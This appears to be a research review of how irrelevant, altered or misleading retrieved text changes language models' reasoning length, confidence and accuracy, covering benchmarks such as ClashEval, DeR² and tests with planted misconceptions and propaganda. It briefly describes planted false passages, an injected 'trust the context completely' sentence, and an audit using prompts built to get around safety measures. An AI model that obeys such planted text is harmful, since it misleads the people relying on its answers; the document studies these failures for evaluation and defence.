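*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested whether irrelevant text changes how a model solves a problem. The researchers gave five models the same problems in four settings. In the baseline, the prompt contained only the problem. In the long-input setting, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, came before the problem. In the multi-turn setting, the problem came second in a chat, after an unrelated one. In the subtask setting, the prompt contained two independent problems, and the researchers divided the length of the reasoning trace by two.

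The table shows the effect of the Shakespeare text on 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Trace tokens, problem alone | Trace tokens, after Shakespeare | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% |
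| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% |

The researchers also used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Traces became shorter in 29 of 30 comparisons across both sets and all three altered settings. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on the maths problems in the multi-turn setting.

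A shorter trace does not always mean a worse answer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut, 74% on the science questions in the multi-turn setting, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b's traces on the same questions were about two thirds shorter, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Difficulty explains some of the variation. When Rodionov and colleagues ran two models 50 times on each of 30 maths problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

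Inserted text shortens traces even when it fits the subject. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote slightly shorter traces than with Shakespeare and were about as accurate. Longer insertions had a larger effect. On an easier set of maths problems, a few hundred added tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer additions shortened them by about half. When the same model answered without a trace, its responses shrank by only 19%, compared with 53% for its traces.

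The researchers read traces by hand and found no sign that the models had misunderstood the task. The models identified the added text as irrelevant and continued with the task. In one trace, Qwen3-32B briefly considered whether the problem came from *Coriolanus*, then returned to the maths.

Most of the missing text would have come after the model's first answer. Qwen3-32B reached a candidate answer after 698 tokens on average instead of 797, 12% sooner, but the rest of the trace, where it checks the result, shrank by 36%. The model was also more likely to stop as soon as it had stated a final answer.

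A trace might be short because the solution was simple, so Rodionov and colleagues separated the effect of the context from that of the trace. They took nearly finished traces, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. Without Shakespeare, 21% of the traces ended within those tokens, compared with 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations without Shakespeare and 5% with the longest addition. Since the traces were identical up to the cut, the extra text must have caused the difference.

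The added text also raised the model's stated confidence. The researchers interrupted reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had written after the Shakespeare text and asked it how likely each partial solution was to be right. They tested the same partial solutions with two prompts. The model gave the top rating to 41% of them when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 85% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

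Making the models check their work recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces from the long-input setting. Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, compared with a baseline of 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the text and 69.3% without it, compared with a baseline of 74.5%. Checking was less effective with the irrelevant text present, and most of Qwen's loss in accuracy was already in the trace. Asking for maximum effort in the prompt did not help much either. gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more, but its traces with Shakespeare in the prompt were still 51% shorter than those without.

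This experiment can help separate the two explanations of why retrieved text causes harm. The Shakespeare text contains no claims about an olympiad problem, so learned trust in such claims can't explain the result, but the model's unfamiliarity with this kind of prompt might. To check this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model further on a tenth of its original reasoning data, with Shakespeare or unrelated chat added to most examples. They then tested it on MATH-500, the easier set, with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt.

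| Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Trace tokens, problem alone | Trace tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 91.4% | 2,671 | 1,908 |
| With further training | 96.1% | 93.8% | 2,869 | 2,806 |

The extra training almost eliminated the shortening of traces, which supports the mismatch explanation for their length. But accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. The model seems to have learned to write traces of the usual length without recovering all of their benefit.

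### Text inserted during the trace

Von Recum and colleagues inserted text into unfinished reasoning traces. They chose problems that nine open models had all solved, cut each model's correct trace at one of five points, altered it, and had the same model continue it eight times. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

When a random Wikipedia paragraph replaced the latest step in their reasoning, most models recovered nearly every time. One continued with "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the two-digit number it had been working on. Recovering made traces on the maths problems 53 to 665% longer, depending on the model.

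Irrelevant text therefore shortened traces when it came before the problem and lengthened them when it interrupted the work. One likely reason is that an interruption, unlike text at the start of a prompt, leaves an obvious break that prompts the model to express doubt. Von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces questioned the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after an irrelevant insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. The experiments also differed in scale (one paragraph compared with 64,000 tokens) and difficulty, since von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could solve. A retrieved passage on the right subject would also be harder to recognise as an intrusion than a paragraph about slavery in a maths problem.

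Another of their changes altered only the form. A separate language model rewrote the trace up to the cut in different words, and the researchers checked a sample to confirm that the content was the same. The share of doubting sentences after the cut fell to about 8%. Seven of the nine models then wrote traces 22 to 62% shorter, and paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy of all seven changes, though accuracy generally stayed high. (The other two models wrote much longer traces, and one of them did so after every kind of change.)

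This is good evidence that form can affect reasoning even when the claims stay the same. The cause seems to be imitation, since the rewriting removed the model's expressions of doubt and the model continued in the more assertive style. Retrieved documents are usually assertive too, but the Wikipedia paragraph increased doubt. Imitation may therefore depend on whether the text reads as an earlier part of the same trace.

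### When documents displace a working method

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* introduces DeR², a benchmark that tests what happens when some of the retrieved documents are helpful. Doctoral students took theoretical papers published from 2023 to 2025 and turned each into a question, an answer, a list of the concepts needed and a reference solution. They then collected documents that explained the concepts, along with distractors on the same subject that did not explain them. Each question has 6.5 documents on average. To keep the questions difficult, the students included only those that a test model failed three times without the concepts and solved in some but not all attempts with them.

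Fourteen models answered the questions under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three individual models and the average for all fourteen.

| Supplied with the question | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
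| List of the concepts needed | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |

Relevant documents on their own helped every model. When distractors were added, every model except GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, 12 of the 14, scored lower than it had with no documents. Inserting documents into the prompt is therefore not enough to harm reasoning on these questions, since relevant documents also interrupt the model's usual way of working and still helped.

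The paper attributes many of the losses to failures of "mode switching", in which a model drops its own workable line of reasoning without building a new one from the documents. The paper also describes models that cite the right concept but then apply a familiar general method instead of the document's procedure.

The paper's error analysis gives this account only limited support. Another language model labelled 50 wrong answers from each of five models in each condition. On average, about 40 of the 50 lacked a needed concept when the model had all the documents, and 39 did when it had none. The counts for faulty reasoning were also about 40 and 39. The labelling model marked an average of 28% of the required concepts as applied, whether the five models had no documents, only relevant ones or the full set. If documents caused a distinct kind of failure, the errors should differ between conditions.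 The labels may be too crude to show a difference, since they also didn't capture whatever raised accuracy when the models had only relevant documents. A stronger test would compare the first steps of a model's traces with and without documents, on questions it solves closed-book.

Truncation may have exaggerated the damage. To fit the models' limits, the researchers cut long inputs to 30,000 characters by removing the middle, and many research papers are longer than that. If the limit applied to the whole set of documents, adding distractors could have pushed out relevant text, and part of the drop from 62.9 to 51.2 would reflect missing evidence. But missing evidence can't explain why so many models did worse with documents than without them, so something about the remaining text must have hurt them.

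Total scores can also understate how many correct answers a model loses, because new successes offset some of the losses. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models alone with the same models inside a harness, the software that lets a model run tools and adds the results to its context. With each of three harnesses, Qwen3.5-27B solved 8 to 13 GPQA-Diamond questions that it had missed alone, but missed 18 to 36 that it had solved alone. Mode switching would produce such gains and losses, but a harness also changes the instructions and the form of the task, so the inserted text may not be the main cause.

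### Drift after tool output

Research on code tools examines more closely what happens just after text is inserted. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train base models to solve maths problems by writing code, reading the output and continuing for several turns. Training was stable with a single turn but often collapsed with more.

Xue and colleagues plotted the probability that the model gave to each token in one failed attempt. Some tokens in the tool output had extremely low probabilities. The model's own text had high probabilities in the first turn and some low ones in the second and third, and it was nonsense by the fourth. They conclude that the tool output was unlike the model's training text and made its next turn more erratic, and that the model then had to continue from its own unfamiliar text.

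The low probabilities of the output's tokens are weak evidence that its form is unfamiliar to the model. A model has little need to run code whose result it can predict, so useful output often contains improbable tokens. The drop in the probabilities of the model's own text is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single attempt.

Reinforcement learning magnifies the effect of improbable tokens. When training updates the model on a token $c$, the size of the gradient at the model's raw output scores is proportional to

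$$\rho\,|\hat A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

$P$ is the model's distribution over possible next tokens, $\hat A$ measures how much better or worse the attempt did than others at the same problem, and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The square root is about 0.14 if the model wrote the likely one and 1.27 if it wrote the other, nine times as much. The ratio $\rho$ can increase this difference. For example, $\rho$ is 10 if a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 since the model wrote it. The training method caps $\rho$ for successful attempts but not for failed ones, so a few improbable tokens in a failed attempt can dominate an update.

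Xue and colleagues had already excluded tool output from the training loss, but training still collapsed. They solved this by discarding every attempt that contained a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. With this filter, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B reached 50.5% on a 2024 maths competition, compared with 22.1% for training without tools. Discarding attempts for improbable tokens or high ratios did not stabilise training. The researchers say that the thresholds are hard to set and that such filters still penalise sound early turns for a later failure. Even so, the result leaves some doubt about whether improbable tokens are the root of the problem.

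Their benchmark scores also show how much practice matters. Before this training, adding the code tool cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.9% to 18.0%. After training with the tool, it scored 88.4%. An unfamiliar format could explain part of the initial drop, but the model also had to learn when and how to use code.

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, try to bound how far an inserted observation can shift the next-token distribution. They measure the shift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. If an observation has $m$ tokens and each shifts the prediction by $\eta$ on average, then

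$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{after}},\,p_{\text{before}})\le m\,\eta$$

By the triangle inequality, the total shift in the model's prediction can't exceed the sum of the shifts from each token. If 20 tokens of output shift the prediction by 0.01 each, the total shift is at most 0.2. For a 300-token passage at the same rate, the limit is 3, which is uninformative because the shift can't exceed 1 anyway.

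The paper then claims that the gap between the model and a stronger teacher model grows by at least an amount proportional to $m\eta$. That does not follow from an upper limit, which allows a long document to cause a large shift but doesn't guarantee one. Successive tokens can shift the prediction in opposite directions, and a long digression may leave the next step of a calculation almost unchanged.

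Zhong and colleagues also measured the gap between a small student model's predictions and its teacher's in 800 attempts by the student. In text-only reasoning, the gap grew gradually. After erroneous tool calls, it grew much faster, and the teacher's predictions became less certain. The researchers therefore gave the teacher less influence at steps where the gap is large. If the gap at some step is four times its size at the first step, the teacher's weight there is about a quarter. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 43.0% on four benchmarks with this method and 36.3% with equal weights. Because the rapid growth followed mistaken calls, it may be due more to the errors than to inserted text in general.

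Zhou and colleagues tracked entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the finished models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, entropy often fell over the tokens that followed tool output, in both correct and incorrect attempts. Some long incorrect attempts had low entropy throughout. These measurements don't show the models' predictions simply becoming more random. They cover only the most probable candidate tokens, and because they are plotted by position after the output, they don't show whether the model was more certain than before the tool call.

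These findings may describe different stages of a model's development. Xue and colleagues studied base models learning to use tools, while Zhou and colleagues tested models already trained to follow instructions, which are more relevant to current products. The results for these instruction-trained models resemble the rise in confidence after Shakespeare, because in both cases a model could be more certain without being more likely to be right.

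Some of these findings may not apply to search. Xue and Zhong and their colleagues used code interpreters, and the harnesses in *AlphaDiana* ran general agent tools such as a command line. The output of code is often a bare number or an error message. A retrieved passage is usually ordinary prose, which a model has seen far more of in training, so its form may disturb the model less. It is also much longer, and no error message appears when it is wrong. The gradient formula applies to any improbable token, but researchers would need to test separately whether search results cause the observed drift.

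### Retrieving reasoning instead of documents

If the form of documents disrupts reasoning, retrieved text that looks like reasoning should work better. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a searchable collection of traces written by Gemini-2-thinking, an older reasoning model, for 59,000 problems, mostly in maths. They removed problems that closely resembled the test questions. For each new problem, they retrieved the three closest items and placed them in the prompt before the model began to reason.

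The table gives percent accuracy on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American maths competition. A difference of five percentage points is only three problems.

| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages from general collections | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Web pages about maths | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Final outputs, without traces | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
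| Full traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Traces in 512-token chunks | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Traces rewritten as key ideas | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Traces rewritten as likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

Retrieved reasoning clearly helped more than web pages about maths, but its form is probably not the main reason. If it were, full traces should have helped most, because they are closest to what a reasoning model writes. Instead, they made no difference to GPT-5's score, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's, and helped Gemini less than the chunks or the two rewritten versions in the table. On GPQA-Diamond, full traces lowered all three models' scores. The rewritten versions read more like advice than a trace, yet they usually beat the full traces and did about as well as the chunks.

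Arabzadeh and colleagues also had different models write traces for the same 59,000 problems. GPT-OSS-120B's AIME score rose to 85.0% with traces from Gemini-2-thinking, but only to 80.0% with its own traces, which should match its style best. GPT-OSS-120B's traces also lowered GPT-5's score on GPQA-Diamond from 83.8% to 52.0%. The content of a retrieved trace evidently matters more than whether it looks like reasoning.

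Useful content is therefore the better explanation for most of the gain. A trace for a related problem can show a method or warn of a mistake, while a web page may only define the terms. The results with final outputs also support this explanation. These outputs came from the same problems but left out the intermediate reasoning, and on AIME they helped each model less than chunks of the traces did.

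Some of Gemini's improvement may have come from added text that helped it finish within the limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. In one example, all eight of its attempts without retrieval stopped mid-sentence. GPT-5 also appears to have written less. Averaged over three benchmarks, the best rewritten traces reduced its cost per question by about 15%, even though they made its prompts longer, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.5%. Shorter reasoning can therefore be an improvement if the added text supplies a method that the model would otherwise have to find.

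*Search-o1* adds a separate step that condenses the retrieved documents before they enter the trace. A gain from this step would not show that the documents' form was the problem, because condensing also removes irrelevant material and shortens the interruption. The rewritten traces in Arabzadeh and colleagues' study show that such editing can help even when it makes the text look less like the model's own reasoning. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would need to present the same method at the same length, once as an encyclopaedia entry and once as a first-person trace.

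## How often models repeat false claims from retrieved text

Repeated falsehoods are easier to count than disrupted reasoning, because researchers can plant a false claim in a passage and look for it in the answer. The rates they report vary widely, from 31% to 63% within a single experiment. The rates depend on the model, the falsehood, and what the researchers count as a failure.

### Counting abandoned answers

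A researcher first asks each question closed-book and keeps the ones that the model answers correctly. The researcher then asks those questions again with a counterfactual passage in the prompt, and counts how many correct answers give way to the false one:

$$\text{repetition rate}=\frac{\text{number of questions with } r(q)=a \text{ and } r(q\mid c')=a'}{\text{number of questions with } r(q)=a}$$

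Here $r(q)$ is the model's closed-book answer to question $q$, $r(q\mid c')$ is its answer when given the counterfactual passage $c'$, $a$ is the correct answer, and $a'$ is the false one.

In the example about France, only the Tokyo passage can raise this rate, and only if the model answered "Paris" closed-book. The other three passages contain no false answer. A model that switched from "Paris" to "Lyon" after reading one of them would be wrong, but it wouldn't be repeating a false claim from the passage.

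In a hypothetical test, a model correctly names 160 of 200 capitals without retrieved text. With passages that name the wrong cities, it repeats the wrong city for 64 of those 160, still gives the right one for 72, and gives a third answer for 24. The repetition rate is 64/160, or 40%, but the model has lost 88 of its 160 correct answers, or 55%.

The rate excludes the 40 capitals that the model didn't know. To make the test fair, the researcher can also supply correct passages about those capitals and count how often the model adopts the right answer.

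### The 2024 baseline

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, ran both tests on six models that were among the strongest of their time. They used GPT-4o to write more than 1,200 questions from web pages on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with an excerpt that contained the answer, which they altered by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

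The table shows the percentage of cases with each outcome. The first three columns of figures cover questions where only the closed-book answer was right, and the last column covers questions where only the passage was right.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Repeated the false one | Gave neither | Adopted a correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
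| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

Only the two OpenAI models overrode correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's headline gives that figure for models in general. Claude Opus repeated falsehoods about half as often as GPT-4o but adopted correct passages just as readily. A model can therefore resist false passages and still use true ones just as well. Llama 3 repeated fewer falsehoods than GPT-4o but kept fewer of its correct answers, because it often gave a third answer that matched neither its original answer nor the passage.

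The models repeated a passage's claim less often the further it was from the truth. In one example, the maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no passage. It repeated the passage's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus repeated the passage's claim about 30% less often than GPT-4o did.

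A model that rejected a passage's claim did not always return to the answer it gave without the passage. Asked for a man's birthplace without the passage, GPT-4o answered "Kharkiv". When given a passage that replaced the true answer, Simferopol, with the comical "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol", apparently inferring the real name from the distorted one. The test set also contains at least one error of its own, since it gives the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres as about 49 seconds.

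Models were less likely to give up a correct answer when they were more confident in it. Kim and colleagues' small models behaved the same way once their training text contained some errors. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer, and plotted it against how often the model preferred the passage. The slope was negative for all six subjects and ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. Raising the closed-book probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would make the model 18 percentage points less likely to follow the passage at the steepest slope, and 4 points less likely at the shallowest.

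This pattern is the basis for a correction. The model answers once with the passage and once without it (closed-book), and a program keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. Tok-RAG makes a similar choice at every token instead of between whole answers. Answers given with a passage have a very different spread of probabilities from closed-book ones, so a calibrated version compares percentiles instead of raw probabilities. For example, if a probability of 0.95 is ordinary for answers with a passage but 0.90 is unusually high for a closed-book answer, the program keeps the closed-book answer.

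| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Wrongly followed the passage | Wrongly kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Raw probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

The 30.4% in the top row is exactly half of GPT-4o's 60.8% in the earlier table. The other models show the same ratio, which the paper does not explain, so the relative changes are safer to use than the percentages themselves. The percentile method removed about two thirds of the errors caused by following false passages, but it made GPT-4o about four times as likely to reject a correct one. The method still did much better than replacing answers at random, which gave 57.5% accuracy at the same rate of wrongly kept answers.

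ClashEval contains far more errors than a normal search would return, and Wu and colleagues warn against using its rates to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Most of its tests also gave the model only one document. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four more, overall accuracy fell, but the models repeated the false claim less often.

### Planted misconceptions

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context compliance" for cases in which retrieved text determines the answer despite conflicting with the model's knowledge. The researchers took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. For each question, they supplied the most common misconception as the only retrieved passage. With an ordinary RAG prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash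 answered 15.0% of the questions correctly.

The 15% figure measures how often the model answered correctly, so the other 85% may include refusals and hedged replies as well as repeated misconceptions. Chen and colleagues did not ask these 500 questions without the retrieved text, so the result doesn't show how often the passage turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They present the test as a worst case, since a real search would rarely return a single passage chosen to mislead.

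They then tried a prompt they call Context-Driven Decomposition, which takes the model through five steps. Applied to the Tokyo passage, the steps would be:

1. Extract the answer that the passage implies, "Tokyo".
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge, "Paris".
3. Compare the two and note that they conflict.
4. Isolate the claim that causes the conflict, and check it against established history or science.
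5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

With this prompt, accuracy on the planted misconceptions rose to 62.0%. However, the model generates its "own" answer with the passage already in its context, so the passage may have influenced that answer too. ClashEval avoids this problem by collecting the model's own answers in a separate closed-book run.

A larger test used 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the alterations by swapping a name, introducing a logical contradiction, shifting a date or adding distracting evidence. The researchers compared the five-step prompt with several others, including a simpler one that told the model to prioritise well-established facts over a passage that contradicted them. The table shows Gemini's percentage accuracy with altered passages.

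| Method | Name swapped | Logical contradiction | Date shifted | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| RAG with conflict instruction | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Five-step prompt | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

The five-step prompt scored clearly higher than the simple instruction on swapped names (88.0% against 79.3%) and contradictions (83.2% against 75.4%). For dates and distracting evidence, the differences were within the margin of error. On average, the simple instruction accounted for about 70% of the total gain over ordinary RAG, so much of the original failure came from the lack of an instruction to check the passage.

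Gemini did better with the altered passages than with no passage (the closed-book row). It scored 88.0% on swapped names, twice its closed-book score, so it can't have relied only on what it already knew. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained other evidence for the right answer, and that their scoring, which matched text strings, may have counted hedged answers as correct. The test therefore partly measures how well a model can work out the right answer from an altered passage.

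The five-step prompt also had a cost. With unaltered passages, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. If $f$ is the share of passages with a false claim, the five-step prompt does better overall only when

$$67.2(1-f)+78.1f>84.9(1-f)+63.0f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f>0.54$$

The method would help overall when used on every question only if more than half of the passages were false. Using it only where a conflict seems likely should help, but it made little difference when the researchers tried it. They had Gemini score how strongly each passage contradicted its answer, and applied the five steps to the 30% of questions with high scores. Accuracy on altered passages was 68.5%, one point above what they would expect from choosing 30% of questions at random.

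The steps themselves seem to matter for Gemini. Average accuracy fell to 65.1% without the isolation step and to 66.0% without the comparison. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. That sentence is partly an instruction to follow the passage, so the drop overstates how much Gemini depended on its stated comparison.

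Three Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026 were less affected by the altered passages even with ordinary RAG, scoring 76.0 to 79.4%. With the five steps, they scored 80.6 to 82.0%. Gemini wrote the false passages, which may have made them less effective against other models. The inserted sentence barely changed the Claude models' accuracy, so writing out the comparison may not have caused their small improvement.

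### Whether following a false passage is an error

Benchmarks differ in how they score an answer that follows a false passage. FaithEval, which tests faithfulness to context, and NQ-Swap count it as a success, while ClashEval and other robustness tests count it as a failure. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule.

Both rules suit some uses. A lawyer who asks what a contract says needs the model to report its terms, however unusual. Similarly, "Tokyo" may be the correct answer to a question about a novel set in an alternative France. But someone who types a factual question into a search product wants to know what is true.

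How often a model repeats false claims from a passage depends partly on whether the prompt tells it to rely on the passage or use its own judgement. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to rely only on the passage, with a loose one that invited reasonable judgement. GPT-4 followed passages less often with the loose prompt, especially when it was confident in the answer it gave without the passage. Chen and colleagues' ordinary RAG prompt asked for an answer "based on the context", so some of Gemini's failures on planted misconceptions could be counted as following the instruction. In a fair test of robustness, the prompt has to state that the passage may be wrong.

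The careful reader of the Tokyo passage answers Paris and points out that the passage contradicts this. That answer would serve both kinds of user, but tests that require one short answer can't reward it properly.

### Misleading posts from real discussions

*Worse than Zero-shot?* tested models on 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to label each claim true or false. For context, the researchers used web searches to collect about 16,000 Reddit posts on the same subjects, which people had written for their own purposes. The prompt included a warning that the context was not always relevant or correct.

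The researchers sorted the posts by having GPT-4 judge each claim from a post alone. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's and misleading if it didn't. About 16% of posts were supporting, 11% misleading and the rest unrelated. Many misleading posts contained no outright falsehood. In one case, a mention of a \$300 million cost led a model to confirm a claim about \$300 billion.

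The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the eight models. A coin toss would score about 50.

| Model | No documents | Top search result | Top five results | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |

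The selection of posts partly explains the low scores in the last column. The researchers labelled a post misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, and other models tend to read such posts the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels matched GPT-4's fairly closely. Still, a model that gave enough weight to its own knowledge would not fall so far below its closed-book score.

The columns for search results better reflect ordinary use. The search returned a misleading post for 21% of claims when it supplied one document and for 45% when it supplied five. Across all eight models, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one document and by up to 12 points with five. Most of the drops were small, but no model gained from retrieval in either setting.

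The researchers also gave 64 of the claims to four people, first without a document and then with one. The two who knew little about politics did better with the documents, while the two experts did about equally well both times. The models did worse with the documents on the same claims. More than half of the documents in this sample were supporting, so there was useful evidence to find. Four people are too few to show how people in general would do.

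### Tests with ordinary web pages

Search results for ordinary factual questions are less adversarial than planted falsehoods or political arguments. As Augenstein noted, they rarely contradict a model's knowledge directly. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) built a test from such documents, using sentences in recent Wikipedia articles and the web pages those sentences cite. A retriever supplied the top five pages for each question, and the prompt encouraged the model to say when it didn't know.

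They separated the questions that each model could answer closed-book from those it couldn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with retrieval for five of the eight models, on questions without false assumptions.

| Model | Knew the answer, search succeeded | Knew the answer, search failed | Didn't know, search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 87.9 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
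| DeepSeek R1 | 96.3 | 82.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7 | 68.2 | 82.7 |

When the search failed, the eight models still gave 68 to 90% of the answers they had known. Models that write a reasoning trace did better than the others, at 82 to 90%. Do and colleagues conclude that leading models are already reliable readers and that developers should focus on improving retrieval. Retrieval was also very useful overall, with GPT-5 answering 39% of the single-step questions from memory and 84% with retrieved pages.

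These figures contradict ClashEval less directly than they seem to, because a search counted as failed when the top five results were missing at least one page with needed evidence, whether or not they contained a false answer. The middle column mostly measures resistance to distractors and incomplete evidence, and some of the lost answers may be "I don't know" responses. Newer models keep most of their knowledge in this situation, which is more common than retrieving a false answer. The results don't show how those models would respond to a convincing falsehood.

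The models did much worse when the falsehood was in the question. Do and colleagues changed a name, date, country or quantity in 200 questions so that they had no valid answer. GPT-5 identified the false assumption in 24% of these questions without retrieved pages and 50.5% with them. GPT-4.1 identified it in only 2.8% with retrieved pages. Do and colleagues suggest that retrieved text biases a model towards attempting an answer.

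### Chatbots that search the web

Tests of finished products measure the search engine and the model together. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, which monitors false claims online. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

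NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page gave only false information, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

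These results are good evidence that current products don't simply repeat whatever a search finds, but they don't measure how often a model repeats a false claim it has retrieved. The stories were so recent that the models may have had no stored knowledge that contradicted the false claims, and the search may have returned a correction alongside the falsehood. A chatbot with a better search engine could do well here even if its model accepted every passage.

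A year earlier, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. Because the methods differ, comparing this with the roughly one quarter of stories that chatbots failed to debunk in 2026 doesn't show whether they improved. According to TechBriefly (2025), the older audit used ten false claims and three kinds of prompt, including malicious prompts designed to get around safety measures. It measured how often chatbots repeated falsehoods, whereas the 2026 figure is based on how often they debunked them, and an answer can do neither. The claims and the range of products also differed.

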